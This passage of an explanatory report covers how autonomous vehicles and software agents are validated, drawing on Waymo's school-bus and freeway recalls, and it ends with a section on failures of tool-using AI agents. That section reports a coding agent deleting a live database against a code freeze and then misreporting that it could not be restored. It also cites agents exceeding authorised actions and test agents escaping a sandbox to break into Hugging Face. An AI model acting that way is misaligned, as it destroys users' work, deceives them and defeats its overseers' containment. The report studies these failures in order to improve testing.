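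Suppose the engineers want to show that the death rate is at most $r$. Before the test, they have confidence $\theta$ that it is at most a smaller rate $\varepsilon$. In the worst case allowed by that statement, the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$ and otherwise only just above $r$, where a bad system is hardest to expose. The chance of $n$ clean miles is $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ for the good system and about $e^{-rn}$ for the bad one. After those miles, confidence in the claim is at least

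$$C = \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-rn}}.$$

These are the miles needed for 95% confidence when $r$ is the human rate from Kalra and Paddock and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $r$.

| Confidence before the test | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

Strong earlier evidence cuts the required distance to little more than a quarter of the original 275 million miles. If the earlier evidence is weak, the requirement exceeds 275 million miles, partly because this calculation uses a stricter standard. It measures how confident someone should be in the claim, while the original calculation measures how surprising the record would be if the claim were false.

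The saving depends on whether evidence justifies the engineers' initial confidence. If they claim 90% but their evidence supports only 50%, then after 76 million failure-free miles they will report 95% confidence when they should report 68%. The starting statement must also be stronger than the claim they want to prove. If $\varepsilon = r$, the formula gives $C = \theta$ however far the cars drive, because the worst-case system would pass the test almost as often as a good one. The engineers also can't use the same miles both to justify the prior and to test the system.

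A company's history can give some initial confidence, but only a long history gives much. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous projects. If we know nothing else about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. That chance is 92% after ten successes and reaches 99% only after 98. The calculation also assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones and that we know the old ones met their targets, which is itself hard to establish.

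### Making rare failures common in a simulator

Simulated runs cost less than road miles, but plain random simulation also needs many runs to measure how often rare failures occur. Suppose a run fails when a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, exceeds 4, and the disturbance follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The failure probability $P$ is then $3.17\times10^{-5}$, or about one run in 32,000. After $N$ plain runs, the relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{NP}$. Reducing that error to 10% therefore takes about 3.2 million runs, of which roughly 100 fail.

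Importance sampling gets the same accuracy from far fewer runs. The tester draws disturbances from a different distribution, $q$, which makes failures common. Each failure then counts only in proportion to how much more likely it would be in real use than in the test:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, I(x_i),$$

where $p$ is the distribution in real use, and $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 if it doesn't.

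Let $q$ be a bell curve of the same width centred on 4. About half the runs now fail. The weight $p(x)/q(x)$ works out as $e^{8-4x}$, so a failure at 4.5 has a weight of $e^{-10}$. It is about 22,000 times more common in the test than in use, and the formula counts it as one 22,000th of a failure. The average of the squared weighted results is $e^{16}Q(8)$, where $Q(8)$ is the chance that a standard normal value exceeds 8. The relative error is therefore

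$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{e^{16}Q(8)}{P^2} - 1\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{4.5}{N}},$$

which falls to 10% after about 450 runs. The tester has replaced 3.2 million runs with 450.

The ideal $q$ would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in use. To choose it, the tester would have to know where all the failures are. That is easy in this example, but with a car or an aircraft the tester has to learn where they are from the runs.

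### Learning where to sample

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, do this with a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts whether an untested case will fail and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round, their program picks three new cases to run on the real system: one where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted border between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. It favours cases that are likely to occur in use. After the last round, the program estimates the failure probability by applying importance sampling to the surrogate, which takes almost no computation to run.

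One study used the flight simulator X-Plane to test a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The search for failures varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a run counted as a failure if the network failed to detect the runway. Of 999 runs, 571 failed. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, so plain sampling would have produced about six failures in the same number of runs. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would need about 17,000 runs to estimate the probability with a relative error of 10%.

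Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so an estimate that has stopped changing could still be wrong. To check their method better, Moss and colleagues tested it on three invented problems with known answers. After 999 runs, their estimates were within 1% of the truth on all three. On one of them, plain sampling had produced no usable estimate after 252,500 runs. These problems and the runway test had only two inputs each, and surrogates of this kind require a lot of computation as inputs and runs increase. The aviation company Xwing funded the work and employed two of the researchers, who said the work was supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

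A drive or a flight involves a new disturbance at every moment, which gives far more than two inputs. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a neural network that looks at the current state of the simulation and chooses the distribution for the next disturbance. For example, it can make a pedestrian slow down just when that would keep them in front of the car. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps:

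$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $d$ is the distribution of disturbance $x_t$ in use when the system is in state $s_t$, and $q$ is the distribution that the network chooses.

They compared this method with plain sampling on four simulated systems, using 50,000 runs per estimate and repeating each estimate ten times.

| System | Failure probability | Average error, plain sampling | Average error, new method |
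|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum that a controller keeps upright | 1 in 51,000 | 81% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 1 in 17,000 | 28% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 1 in 45,000 | 54% | 18% |
| F-16 fighter avoiding the ground | 1 in 15,000 | 74% | 9% |

At the crosswalk, plain sampling would need about 1.7 million runs to reach a 10% error, so the new method needed roughly 97% fewer runs. The saving is real, but its exact size is uncertain because the "true" probabilities are themselves estimates from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs contain only about 200 failures, so the reference value has an uncertainty of about 7%, which is larger than the new method's measured error. The systems were also simple. The car followed a standard mathematical model of how drivers keep their distance and had no learned perception, although the test added errors to the pedestrian's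 detected position and speed.

### Precise estimates that are wrong

Importance sampling reduces the error due to chance, but it can't correct a wrong model of the disturbances. If the gusts in the earlier example vary 10% more in reality than in the tester's model, the true failure probability is more than four times the estimate. If they vary 20% more, it is over thirteen times the estimate. More runs only bring the tester closer to $3.17\times10^{-5}$, the failure probability under the wrong model. Estimates of rare failures are especially sensitive to the model because they depend on the extremes of the distribution, where real data is scarcest. Moss and colleagues stress that their 0.58% depends heavily on an assumed spread of approach angles, and they recommend fitting it to recorded flights. Errors in the simulator add to those in the disturbance model.

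An estimate can also miss a kind of failure completely. Suppose the run also fails when the gust is below −4, from the other side. The true probability doubles to $6.3\times10^{-5}$. A tester who still samples from the curve centred on 4 will in practice never draw a gust below −4, and will again report $3.17\times10^{-5}$ with an error of about 10%. The formula is unbiased in theory, because an endless series of runs would eventually include such a gust and the formula would give it an enormous weight. But the results of 450 runs would give no sign that half the failures are missing.

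This happened in Delecki and colleagues' experiment with a pendulum that can fall to the left or to the right. An older method they used for comparison learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, but they varied so little between repetitions that they looked reliable. Estimates from plain sampling varied far more, so a tester who repeated it could at least see not to trust a single result.

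Searching widely can make the estimated failure probability more accurate. Moss and colleagues tested parts of their method separately on an invented problem with two separate failure regions, using 90 runs. The estimate was off by 94% when the method searched only along the border of known failures, but by only 4% when it searched only uncertain areas, which was almost as good as the full method. As in falsification, though, a search that varies only the approach angle and distance won't reveal that a detector fails in fog.

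### The safety case

Mileage, simulation and proof each leave out something important, so developers combine them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that a robotaxi is safe enough to carry passengers in one city. Narrower claims about detecting pedestrians, braking, pulling over and remote assistance support it, and each has its own tests and a statement of what those tests assume.

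UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around this idea. It lists subjects that the safety case must address and mistakes to avoid, and it calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no required mileage. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. Waymo says publicly that it aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", and that it sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour or the running of the service. Outsiders can see from this how Waymo organises its argument, but they need the underlying evidence to judge whether the argument is right.

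Combining evidence doesn't necessarily add much confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a product that was built with a successful development method and then passed a long test without failure. They found that the combined evidence justified more confidence than the test alone, but not dramatically more. They also complained that most such arguments combine evidence informally and often unconvincingly. Different pieces of evidence may also omit the same hazard. If nobody on the team thought of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, that case will be missing from the hazard analysis, the simulated scenarios and the disturbance model, and all three will appear to show that the car is safe.

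Critics add that a safety case can be written to persuade. The people who write it usually work for the company that wants to launch the product, and their task is to argue that the product is safe. Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, argues that this encourages them to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She thinks analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe.

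The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the document had missed the fire hazard. The review also found that the people preparing it widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

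The criticism applies most strongly to a safety case that no result could contradict. UL 4600 is meant to prevent this by having developers attach measurable indicators to their claims and keep checking those indicators after launch. For example, the claim that the car stays stopped for a signalling school bus would fail the first time a car drove off too early. The company would then have to correct either the car or the argument.

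## Do repairs hold, and what limits the harm until they do?

Waymo has twice repaired its cars after a series of violations, and the same kind of violation has recurred. Its cars continued to pass stopped school buses after a software fix in November 2025, and they drove into closed freeway lanes again after a fix in June 2026. Both fixes may still have helped. The later incidents may have had other causes, and we can learn little from a count of incidents without knowing how many stopped buses or closed lanes the cars encountered.

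### School buses

An update introduced the school-bus fault, in which the software classed some waiting cars as being in the bus's way, so they drove on. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo traces the fault to the driverless software it released on 20 August 2025 and deployed broadly in mid-September. Waymo changed its prediction software in that release but does not state in the filing whether that software was a learned component.

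On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children getting off, and continued along the other side of the bus past the extended stop arm. The agency learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

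Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. It filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, after every car had received the new software.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, listed more incidents. On 20 November it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). Four days later, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited the district's 19 incidents and asked Waymo whether it would comply (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined to suspend service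 and said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

According to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district complained that five of its incidents came after Waymo assured it on 5 November that the problem was under control. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars ran the old software until 17 November. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* provides stronger evidence, reporting at least four more violations in Austin between the update and 23 January 2026. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives a total of 23 for Austin, and nine for Atlanta since May 2025. The Atlanta count starts three months before the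 faulty release, so it may include violations with a different cause.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

One violation after the fix was caused by a remote assistant's wrong answer, which no change to the car's handling of priority vehicles could have prevented. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus in Austin was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

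The Waymo car was right to stop for the bus, but a person overruled it. The recall repair could therefore have been working perfectly, and a test of the driving software alone would have scored the car's first response as correct. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

Remote assistance therefore needs an error rate of its own. Suppose a car asks for help at 5% of the buses it meets, and assistants wrongly tell it to go in 1% of those cases (both numbers are invented). The car then passes

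$$0.05 \times 0.01 = \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

of all the signalling buses it meets, even if its software never makes a mistake. For a limit of one violation in 10,000 encounters, assistants could be wrong at most once in 500 questions. Asking two assistants would help if their mistakes were independent, but two people looking at the same poor view of a bus may well misread it in the same way.

A wrong "no" from the assistant is also much more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it can send the car past a child, while a wrong "yes" makes the car wait. A safer design would treat "no" as permission to go only if the car's own sensors don't contradict it, or would ask the assistant again while the bus remains stopped. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered as they did.

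### Counting violations without counting buses

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a software fix for running school bus stop signs was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair on 17 November 2025. NHTSA refers to "a large number" of incidents but gives no total, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

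Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the query. If the weekly rate had stayed the same, and NHTSA had looked equally hard at both periods, about 36 of every 45 incidents, or 80%, would have come after the fix. If the share was 60% instead, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. The repair could therefore have helped a great deal and still left a problem that needed a second repair.

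Waymo says that none of these events involved a collision, that its cars improved after the update, and that they do better than human drivers around school buses. It also said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The lack of citations is encouraging, but violations may still have occurred, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it.

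To judge these claims, we need to know how many signalling buses the cars met. The closest Waymo has come to giving that number is a statement by its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, that its cars handle "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week across the United States. The table uses invented encounter numbers to show what at least four violations in Austin could mean over the roughly seven school weeks between the update and 23 January.

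| Signalling buses met in Austin each week | Total over seven weeks | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,400 | 1 in 350 |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 1 in 1,750 |
| 5,000 | 35,000 | 1 in 8,750 |

The comparison with human drivers also lacks a count of encounters. Peña noted that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year, or about 5,000 in half a school year. Waymo's 23 violations in a similar period come to about 0.5% of that, so its cars did better than people once did only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin. The district has since reduced violations by human drivers, so Waymo's cars would need a lower violation rate to do better than people do now. They may well have one, but nobody outside Waymo can check unless it publishes its encounters.

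About two dozen violations without a collision are only weak evidence of safety, because the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision per violation is still about 12%. That is far above any acceptable risk when a car passes a bus that is unloading children.

School-bus encounters are at least common enough to measure the violation rate. By the zero-failure bound of $3/n$, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, a rate below one in 10,000. With one violation, it would need about 47,000. If "thousands" means 3,000 a week, Waymo's fleet would reach 30,000 encounters in ten school weeks.

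The encounters also have to be representative. A bus that stops directly ahead on a clear afternoon is an easy case, and 30,000 such encounters would show little about how the software handles a bus seen from a side street at dawn. The software has to stay essentially the same throughout, and the count has to include cases in which a remote assistant answered, or it would miss failures like the one on 12 January. These conditions are demanding, but they are far easier to meet than driving the hundreds of millions of miles needed to assess the rate of deaths.

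### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began using freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Five months later, its cars started driving into construction zones.

| Date | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Six in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learn of closures and respond to them |
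| 18 May | Seven in the Bay Area, where cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, then changed the software |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven involving closed lanes | Stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere while it works on another remedy |

The April and May incidents led to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in which Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. Waymo says the cars entered construction zones in May either because they failed to recognise them or because they put avoiding another freeway hazard ahead of staying out. The second reason resembles the school-bus fault, in which a sensible rule about not blocking other vehicles overrode the rule to stay put. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that one passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up in a construction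 zone in May, with police in the distance.

The June software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car in suspected zones. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 29 July, Holt (2026) reported the return in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. A day later, Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected the cars to be on Bay Area freeways within days.

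On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the incidents followed the corrective actions taken in response to the May entries. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market the same day but kept testing with people behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

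Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent fix at the end of November. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal and something then blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished repairing that fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

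Each freeway repair seems to have addressed the most recent way cars had entered a closed lane. Better information about planned closures helps a car avoid a closed ramp, but it may not help a car that misreads a row of cones on an open freeway, and it can't help with a moving police roadblock that appears on no schedule. These are all the same hazard to a road worker, so engineers who want to know whether a repair has held should test it against many forms of that hazard, including ones that have not yet occurred.

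We can't tell from the freeway counts whether the June software reduced the rate of incidents, because Waymo has not published how many closed lanes its cars passed correctly. Its cars may also have met more closed lanes because it expanded freeway service to Miami in May and to Austin in September. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn incidents. The calculation used for the buses gives an upper limit of about 24% on the chance of a collision per incident.

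### How a repair can break something else

When a change breaks something that used to work, engineers call it a regression. To find regressions, they rerun a set of old tests on every new version. For a driverless car, the set might include simulated scenes, recorded drives and runs on a closed track. The August 2025 release caused a regression in how the cars behaved around school buses.

A software update can reduce the total number of failures while introducing new ones. Suppose the old software fails 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the new software fails 60. The new version may have repaired 80 scenes and broken 40 that used to pass. Testers need to examine those 40 separately, because one new failure involving a child at a bus stop could be more serious than many repaired parking errors.

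Learned components are especially prone to this, because the same parameters affect the response to many different inputs. Take a very small detector that decides whether to stop for a vehicle. It looks at two features, the brightness of the flashing lights ($x_1$) and the vehicle's resemblance to a bus ($x_2$), and computes

$$s = 0.3\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2.$$

The car stops if $s$ is above 0.5. A school bus with $x = (1, 1)$ scores 0.4, so the car drives on. An engineer corrects this with one training step, which adds 0.1 times each feature of the bus to the matching weight. The weights become 0.4 and 0.2, the bus scores 0.6, and the car stops.

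But the detector's response to other vehicles has changed as well. A roadside repair truck with very bright lights, $x' = (1.5, 0)$, used to score 0.45, and the car drove past it. It now scores 0.60, so the car stops in a moving lane for no reason. In general, the step changes the score of any other input $x'$ by

$$\Delta s = 0.1\,(x \cdot x'),$$

so the more features an input shares with the bus, the more its score changes. In a network with millions of parameters, nobody can list in advance which scenes share features with the repaired one. The aircraft taxiing system TaxiNet, for example, did worse overall after further training on only the runway crossing where it had failed.

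Ordinary rules can cause regressions too. Giving construction zones more weight against other hazards, as Waymo did in June, could make a car brake sharply for a suspected zone when a lorry is close behind. A regression set for that repair would need scenes where staying out of the zone should come first, scenes where avoiding another hazard should, and harmless lookalikes, such as stray cones beside an open lane.

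Improving one component can also make the car drive worse. A new prediction network might forecast other drivers' movements more accurately on average and still trigger a rule that the old network never triggered. Testers therefore have to rerun complete drives after a single part changes.

Regression sets are limited because they grow from known failures. Engineers may also tune the software until it passes those particular scenes. The test is fairer if it includes variations that the people making the repair have not seen, such as different bus models, road layouts and lighting.

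### Keeping the cars away from the hazard

A company can narrow the operating domain within hours, without knowing what caused a fault. Waymo did this after one of its cars drove into floodwater and again when it took its cars off the freeways.

Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents of 18 May. But in November, it suspended freeway rides six days after the entries on Route 101, and three of the eleven closed-lane incidents happened during those six days. A limit agreed in advance, such as "two entries in a week suspend freeway service", would make the response depend less on what managers decide under pressure.

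Waymo refused the restriction that Austin's schools asked for, which would have removed about eight hours of service each school day, probably including some of the busiest. The restriction would also have prevented the violation of 12 January, which happened at 7:55 a.m. There is a serious argument for refusing, because many of the lost trips would have moved to human drivers, who injure people more often per mile. Waymo might have kept most of the restriction's benefit by routing its cars away from streets with bus stops when children board, provided that the district shared its timetable and the buses kept to it.

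Restricting the domain also moves risk elsewhere. A taxi that can't use the freeway takes city streets instead, where it meets more pedestrians. And the restriction works only if the company knows in advance where the hazard will be, so it can exclude freeways from the map but not the places where police are about to stop traffic.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that watches the running system and warns or intervenes when a condition no longer holds. For the school bus, it could block any command to move a stopped car while the bus is signaling. This check doesn't depend on why the driving software issued the command, so it could work even if nobody has diagnosed the fault.

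A monitor's value depends on how often it misses mistakes and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driving software wrongly moves off at one school bus in 1,000, and that a monitor catches 90% of these mistakes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary encounters. In 10,000 encounters, the monitor catches nine of the 10 mistakes and needlessly holds the car about 100 times. This is worthwhile at a school bus, where a needless wait does little harm, but on a freeway a hundred unnecessary stops could cause more harm than the mistakes.

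Changing conditions can weaken the monitor. If heavy rain cuts its detection rate to 50% and raises its false-alarm rate to 5%, it catches only five of the ten mistakes and holds the car about 500 times. If each alarm also sends a question to remote assistance, a storm could produce the kind of queue that stranded Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout.

The small-car experiment by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella illustrates this trade-off on laps with distorted camera images. Flagging the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty would have caught 84% of those that failed on the real track (21 of 25), but also flagged 34% of those that went well (21 of 61). A useful monitor on a road would need far fewer false alarms. Its task would also be harder, because it would have to raise the alarm before the car left its lane, whereas this calculation judged complete laps afterwards.

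A monitor can respond gradually instead of stopping the car. The June freeway software slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone. Slowing from 65 to 45 mph roughly halves the energy of any collision and gives the car more time to determine whether the cones ahead mark a closed lane. But the car won't slow down if the software detects no sign of a zone, and a monitor that uses the same cameras and similar training data as the driving software may miss the same cones.

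### A simple backup controller

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, adds a backup controller to the monitor. A complex controller, which may be learned, runs the system most of the time. The backup is much simpler, so engineers can analyse it thoroughly. A switching program gives the backup control just before the system reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe.

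Take a car driving at 8 m/s towards a pedestrian who is standing still. The backup does only one thing, which is to brake at $b = 8$ m/s². The switching program checks the situation every $\Delta = 0.1$ seconds, and in that time the main controller might accelerate at up to $a = 2$ m/s². The backup must take over unless the distance to the pedestrian is greater than

$$v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2 + \frac{(v + a\Delta)^2}{2b} = 0.8 + 0.01 + 4.2 \approx 5.0 \text{ metres.}$$

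Above that distance, the backup can still stop the car in time, whatever the main controller does in the next tenth of a second. Engineers can prove this without understanding the learned controller, but the proof assumes that the brakes and the switching program work and that the measured distance is accurate. At 29 m/s (65 mph) on a road that allows braking at only 6 m/s², the same formula gives 74 metres, so the car needs sensors that reliably detect a person at that range.

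The design suits the school-bus fault well, because the car has already stopped and the safe backup action is to stay there. It is a poor fit for freeway construction zones, where a car already among the cones at 65 mph can stop in a lane where people are working or steer back through the cones into fast traffic, and neither is plainly safe. Even a simple fallback can do harm, as when the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. A backup for freeways would need to slow the car and change lanes before the closure begins, so it would no longer be very simple.

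Perception limits the guarantee in both cases, because the proof relies on the distance the switching program receives. If the detector misses the pedestrian, or places them two metres too far away, the program hands over control too late or not at all.

### Releasing to a few cars first

In a staged release, a company installs new software on part of its fleet and watches for problems before extending it to more cars. This limits how many cars can fail at once, and it can expose regressions that testing missed. Waymo released its school-bus fix this way over 12 days.

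A staged rollout works much better for catching common faults than rare ones. Suppose the fleet meets 3,000 signalling buses a week, and 5% of the cars get the new software. Those cars meet 150 buses a week. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one encounter in 1,000, they need about 3,000 encounters, which takes 20 weeks. The whole fleet would reach that number in one week, with about three violations on average.

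The August 2025 release, for example, took almost four weeks to reach broad deployment in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, after most cars already had the software. Waymo could improve its chances of catching such problems earlier by sending the first updated cars, with a trained driver on board, where the relevant scenes are common, such as streets with many school-bus stops. It would have to stage the rarest scenes on a track.

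A staged release also needs a quick way to restore the previous version. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the repair, and all 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault fell within that period. Reverting might have been faster, since the older software had not shown this fault, but it would also have undone any improvements in the August release. A company can make that choice quickly only if it has kept the older version ready to run and knows which of its faults would come back.

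## What failures have software agents shown when they act through tools?

Software agents have deleted their users' data, misreported their own work and, during safety tests, broken into the systems of real organisations. Nearly all well-documented cases date from 2025 and 2026. Failures in ordinary use and in tests need separate treatment because a customer's agent normally runs with its safety filters on, whereas the agents in these tests ran with filters off and had instructions to attack something.

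### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and repeated the instruction several times. The agent reportedly deleted the application's live database anyway, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records about AI agents.

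The agent then wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin reported in posts reproduced by LatestLY that he got it back. NDTV quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, calling the deletion "unacceptable". According to Fortune (2025), Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its restore function and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

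Lemkin's freeze existed only as text the agent had read, and the database still accepted the agent's commands. Separating the databases works whatever caused the fault, as does keeping robotaxis off freeways. A tester who relied on the agent's false message about the backup would have recorded a permanent loss, so a test has to check the database itself.

Public records can contain the same mistake. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, refers to "permanent data loss", which contradicts Lemkin's account.

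### Damage in 20,574 coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing how often agents do damage than a single case can, because it counts sessions as well as failures. The researchers collected 20,574 logs that developers had shared publicly and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed almost half of these for lack of evidence, which left 16,118 episodes.

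| Cost of the episode | Episodes | Per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's effort or trust | about 14,590 | 709 |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 1,361 | 66 |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 11 | 0.5 |
| No cost, or cost not visible in the log | about 160 | 8 |

A session can contain several episodes, so these figures are not shares of sessions. In most of the 11 serious cases, an agent went beyond what the developer had authorised, for instance by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting work not yet saved to the project's history.

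Small labelling errors could change the figure of 11 substantially. When Tang and colleagues compared the model's severity labels with those of human experts, only 64% matched. If the model had missed serious damage in just 0.1% of the other episodes, the 16 additional cases would more than double the total. The count also leaves out any damage that the developer didn't notice or repaired without comment.

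These figures come from agents working under supervision. Among the episodes whose resolution is visible in the log, the agent corrected itself in 3% and the developer had to object in 91%. Uber's test car in Tempe also relied on a person to catch its errors. Developers may watch less closely when they hand over longer tasks from a command line. In command-line sessions, 39% of damaging episodes affected the wider project or outside systems, compared with 14% in code editors. But the two groups used different agents for different work, so supervision may not explain the gap.

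Episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Breaking an explicit instruction and misreporting the work, the two things Replit's agent did, made up a growing share of episodes, but because the overall rate fell, neither necessarily became more frequent. Episodes also clustered within projects. After a session with an episode, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. A tester who treated a thousand sessions from a few projects as independent trials would therefore be too certain of the results.

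Lasting damage is much more common in collections of incident reports than in Tang and colleagues' logs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports that show whether the user could recover the data, 40% involved a total or partial permanent loss. In the logs, only 0.8% of damaging episodes were hard to reverse. The definitions differ, but much of the gap is probably because developers who can quickly restore a file have little reason to report the incident.

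This kind of selection strongly affects the percentage of records that involve harm in Kumar and colleagues' registry. Among the 336 records in which an agent based on generative AI took the action, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. Across the whole registry, harm occurred in 179 of 202 records of attacks and accidents, but in only 5 of 285 records in which researchers demonstrated or disclosed a weakness. The overall percentage would fall if researchers published more demonstrations, even if agents behaved as before. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, say that their data can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

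### A sealed test that agents left

AI developers measure hacking ability by giving an agent a target inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from real systems. They switch off some safety filters so that the result reflects what the model can do. The test is safe only if the agent cannot reach real systems from the sandbox.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give the dates.

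| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an evaluation, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity takes the shared service down, and OpenAI finds that they had gained control of it |
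| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber evaluations after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents begin to get out again through a different weakness |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
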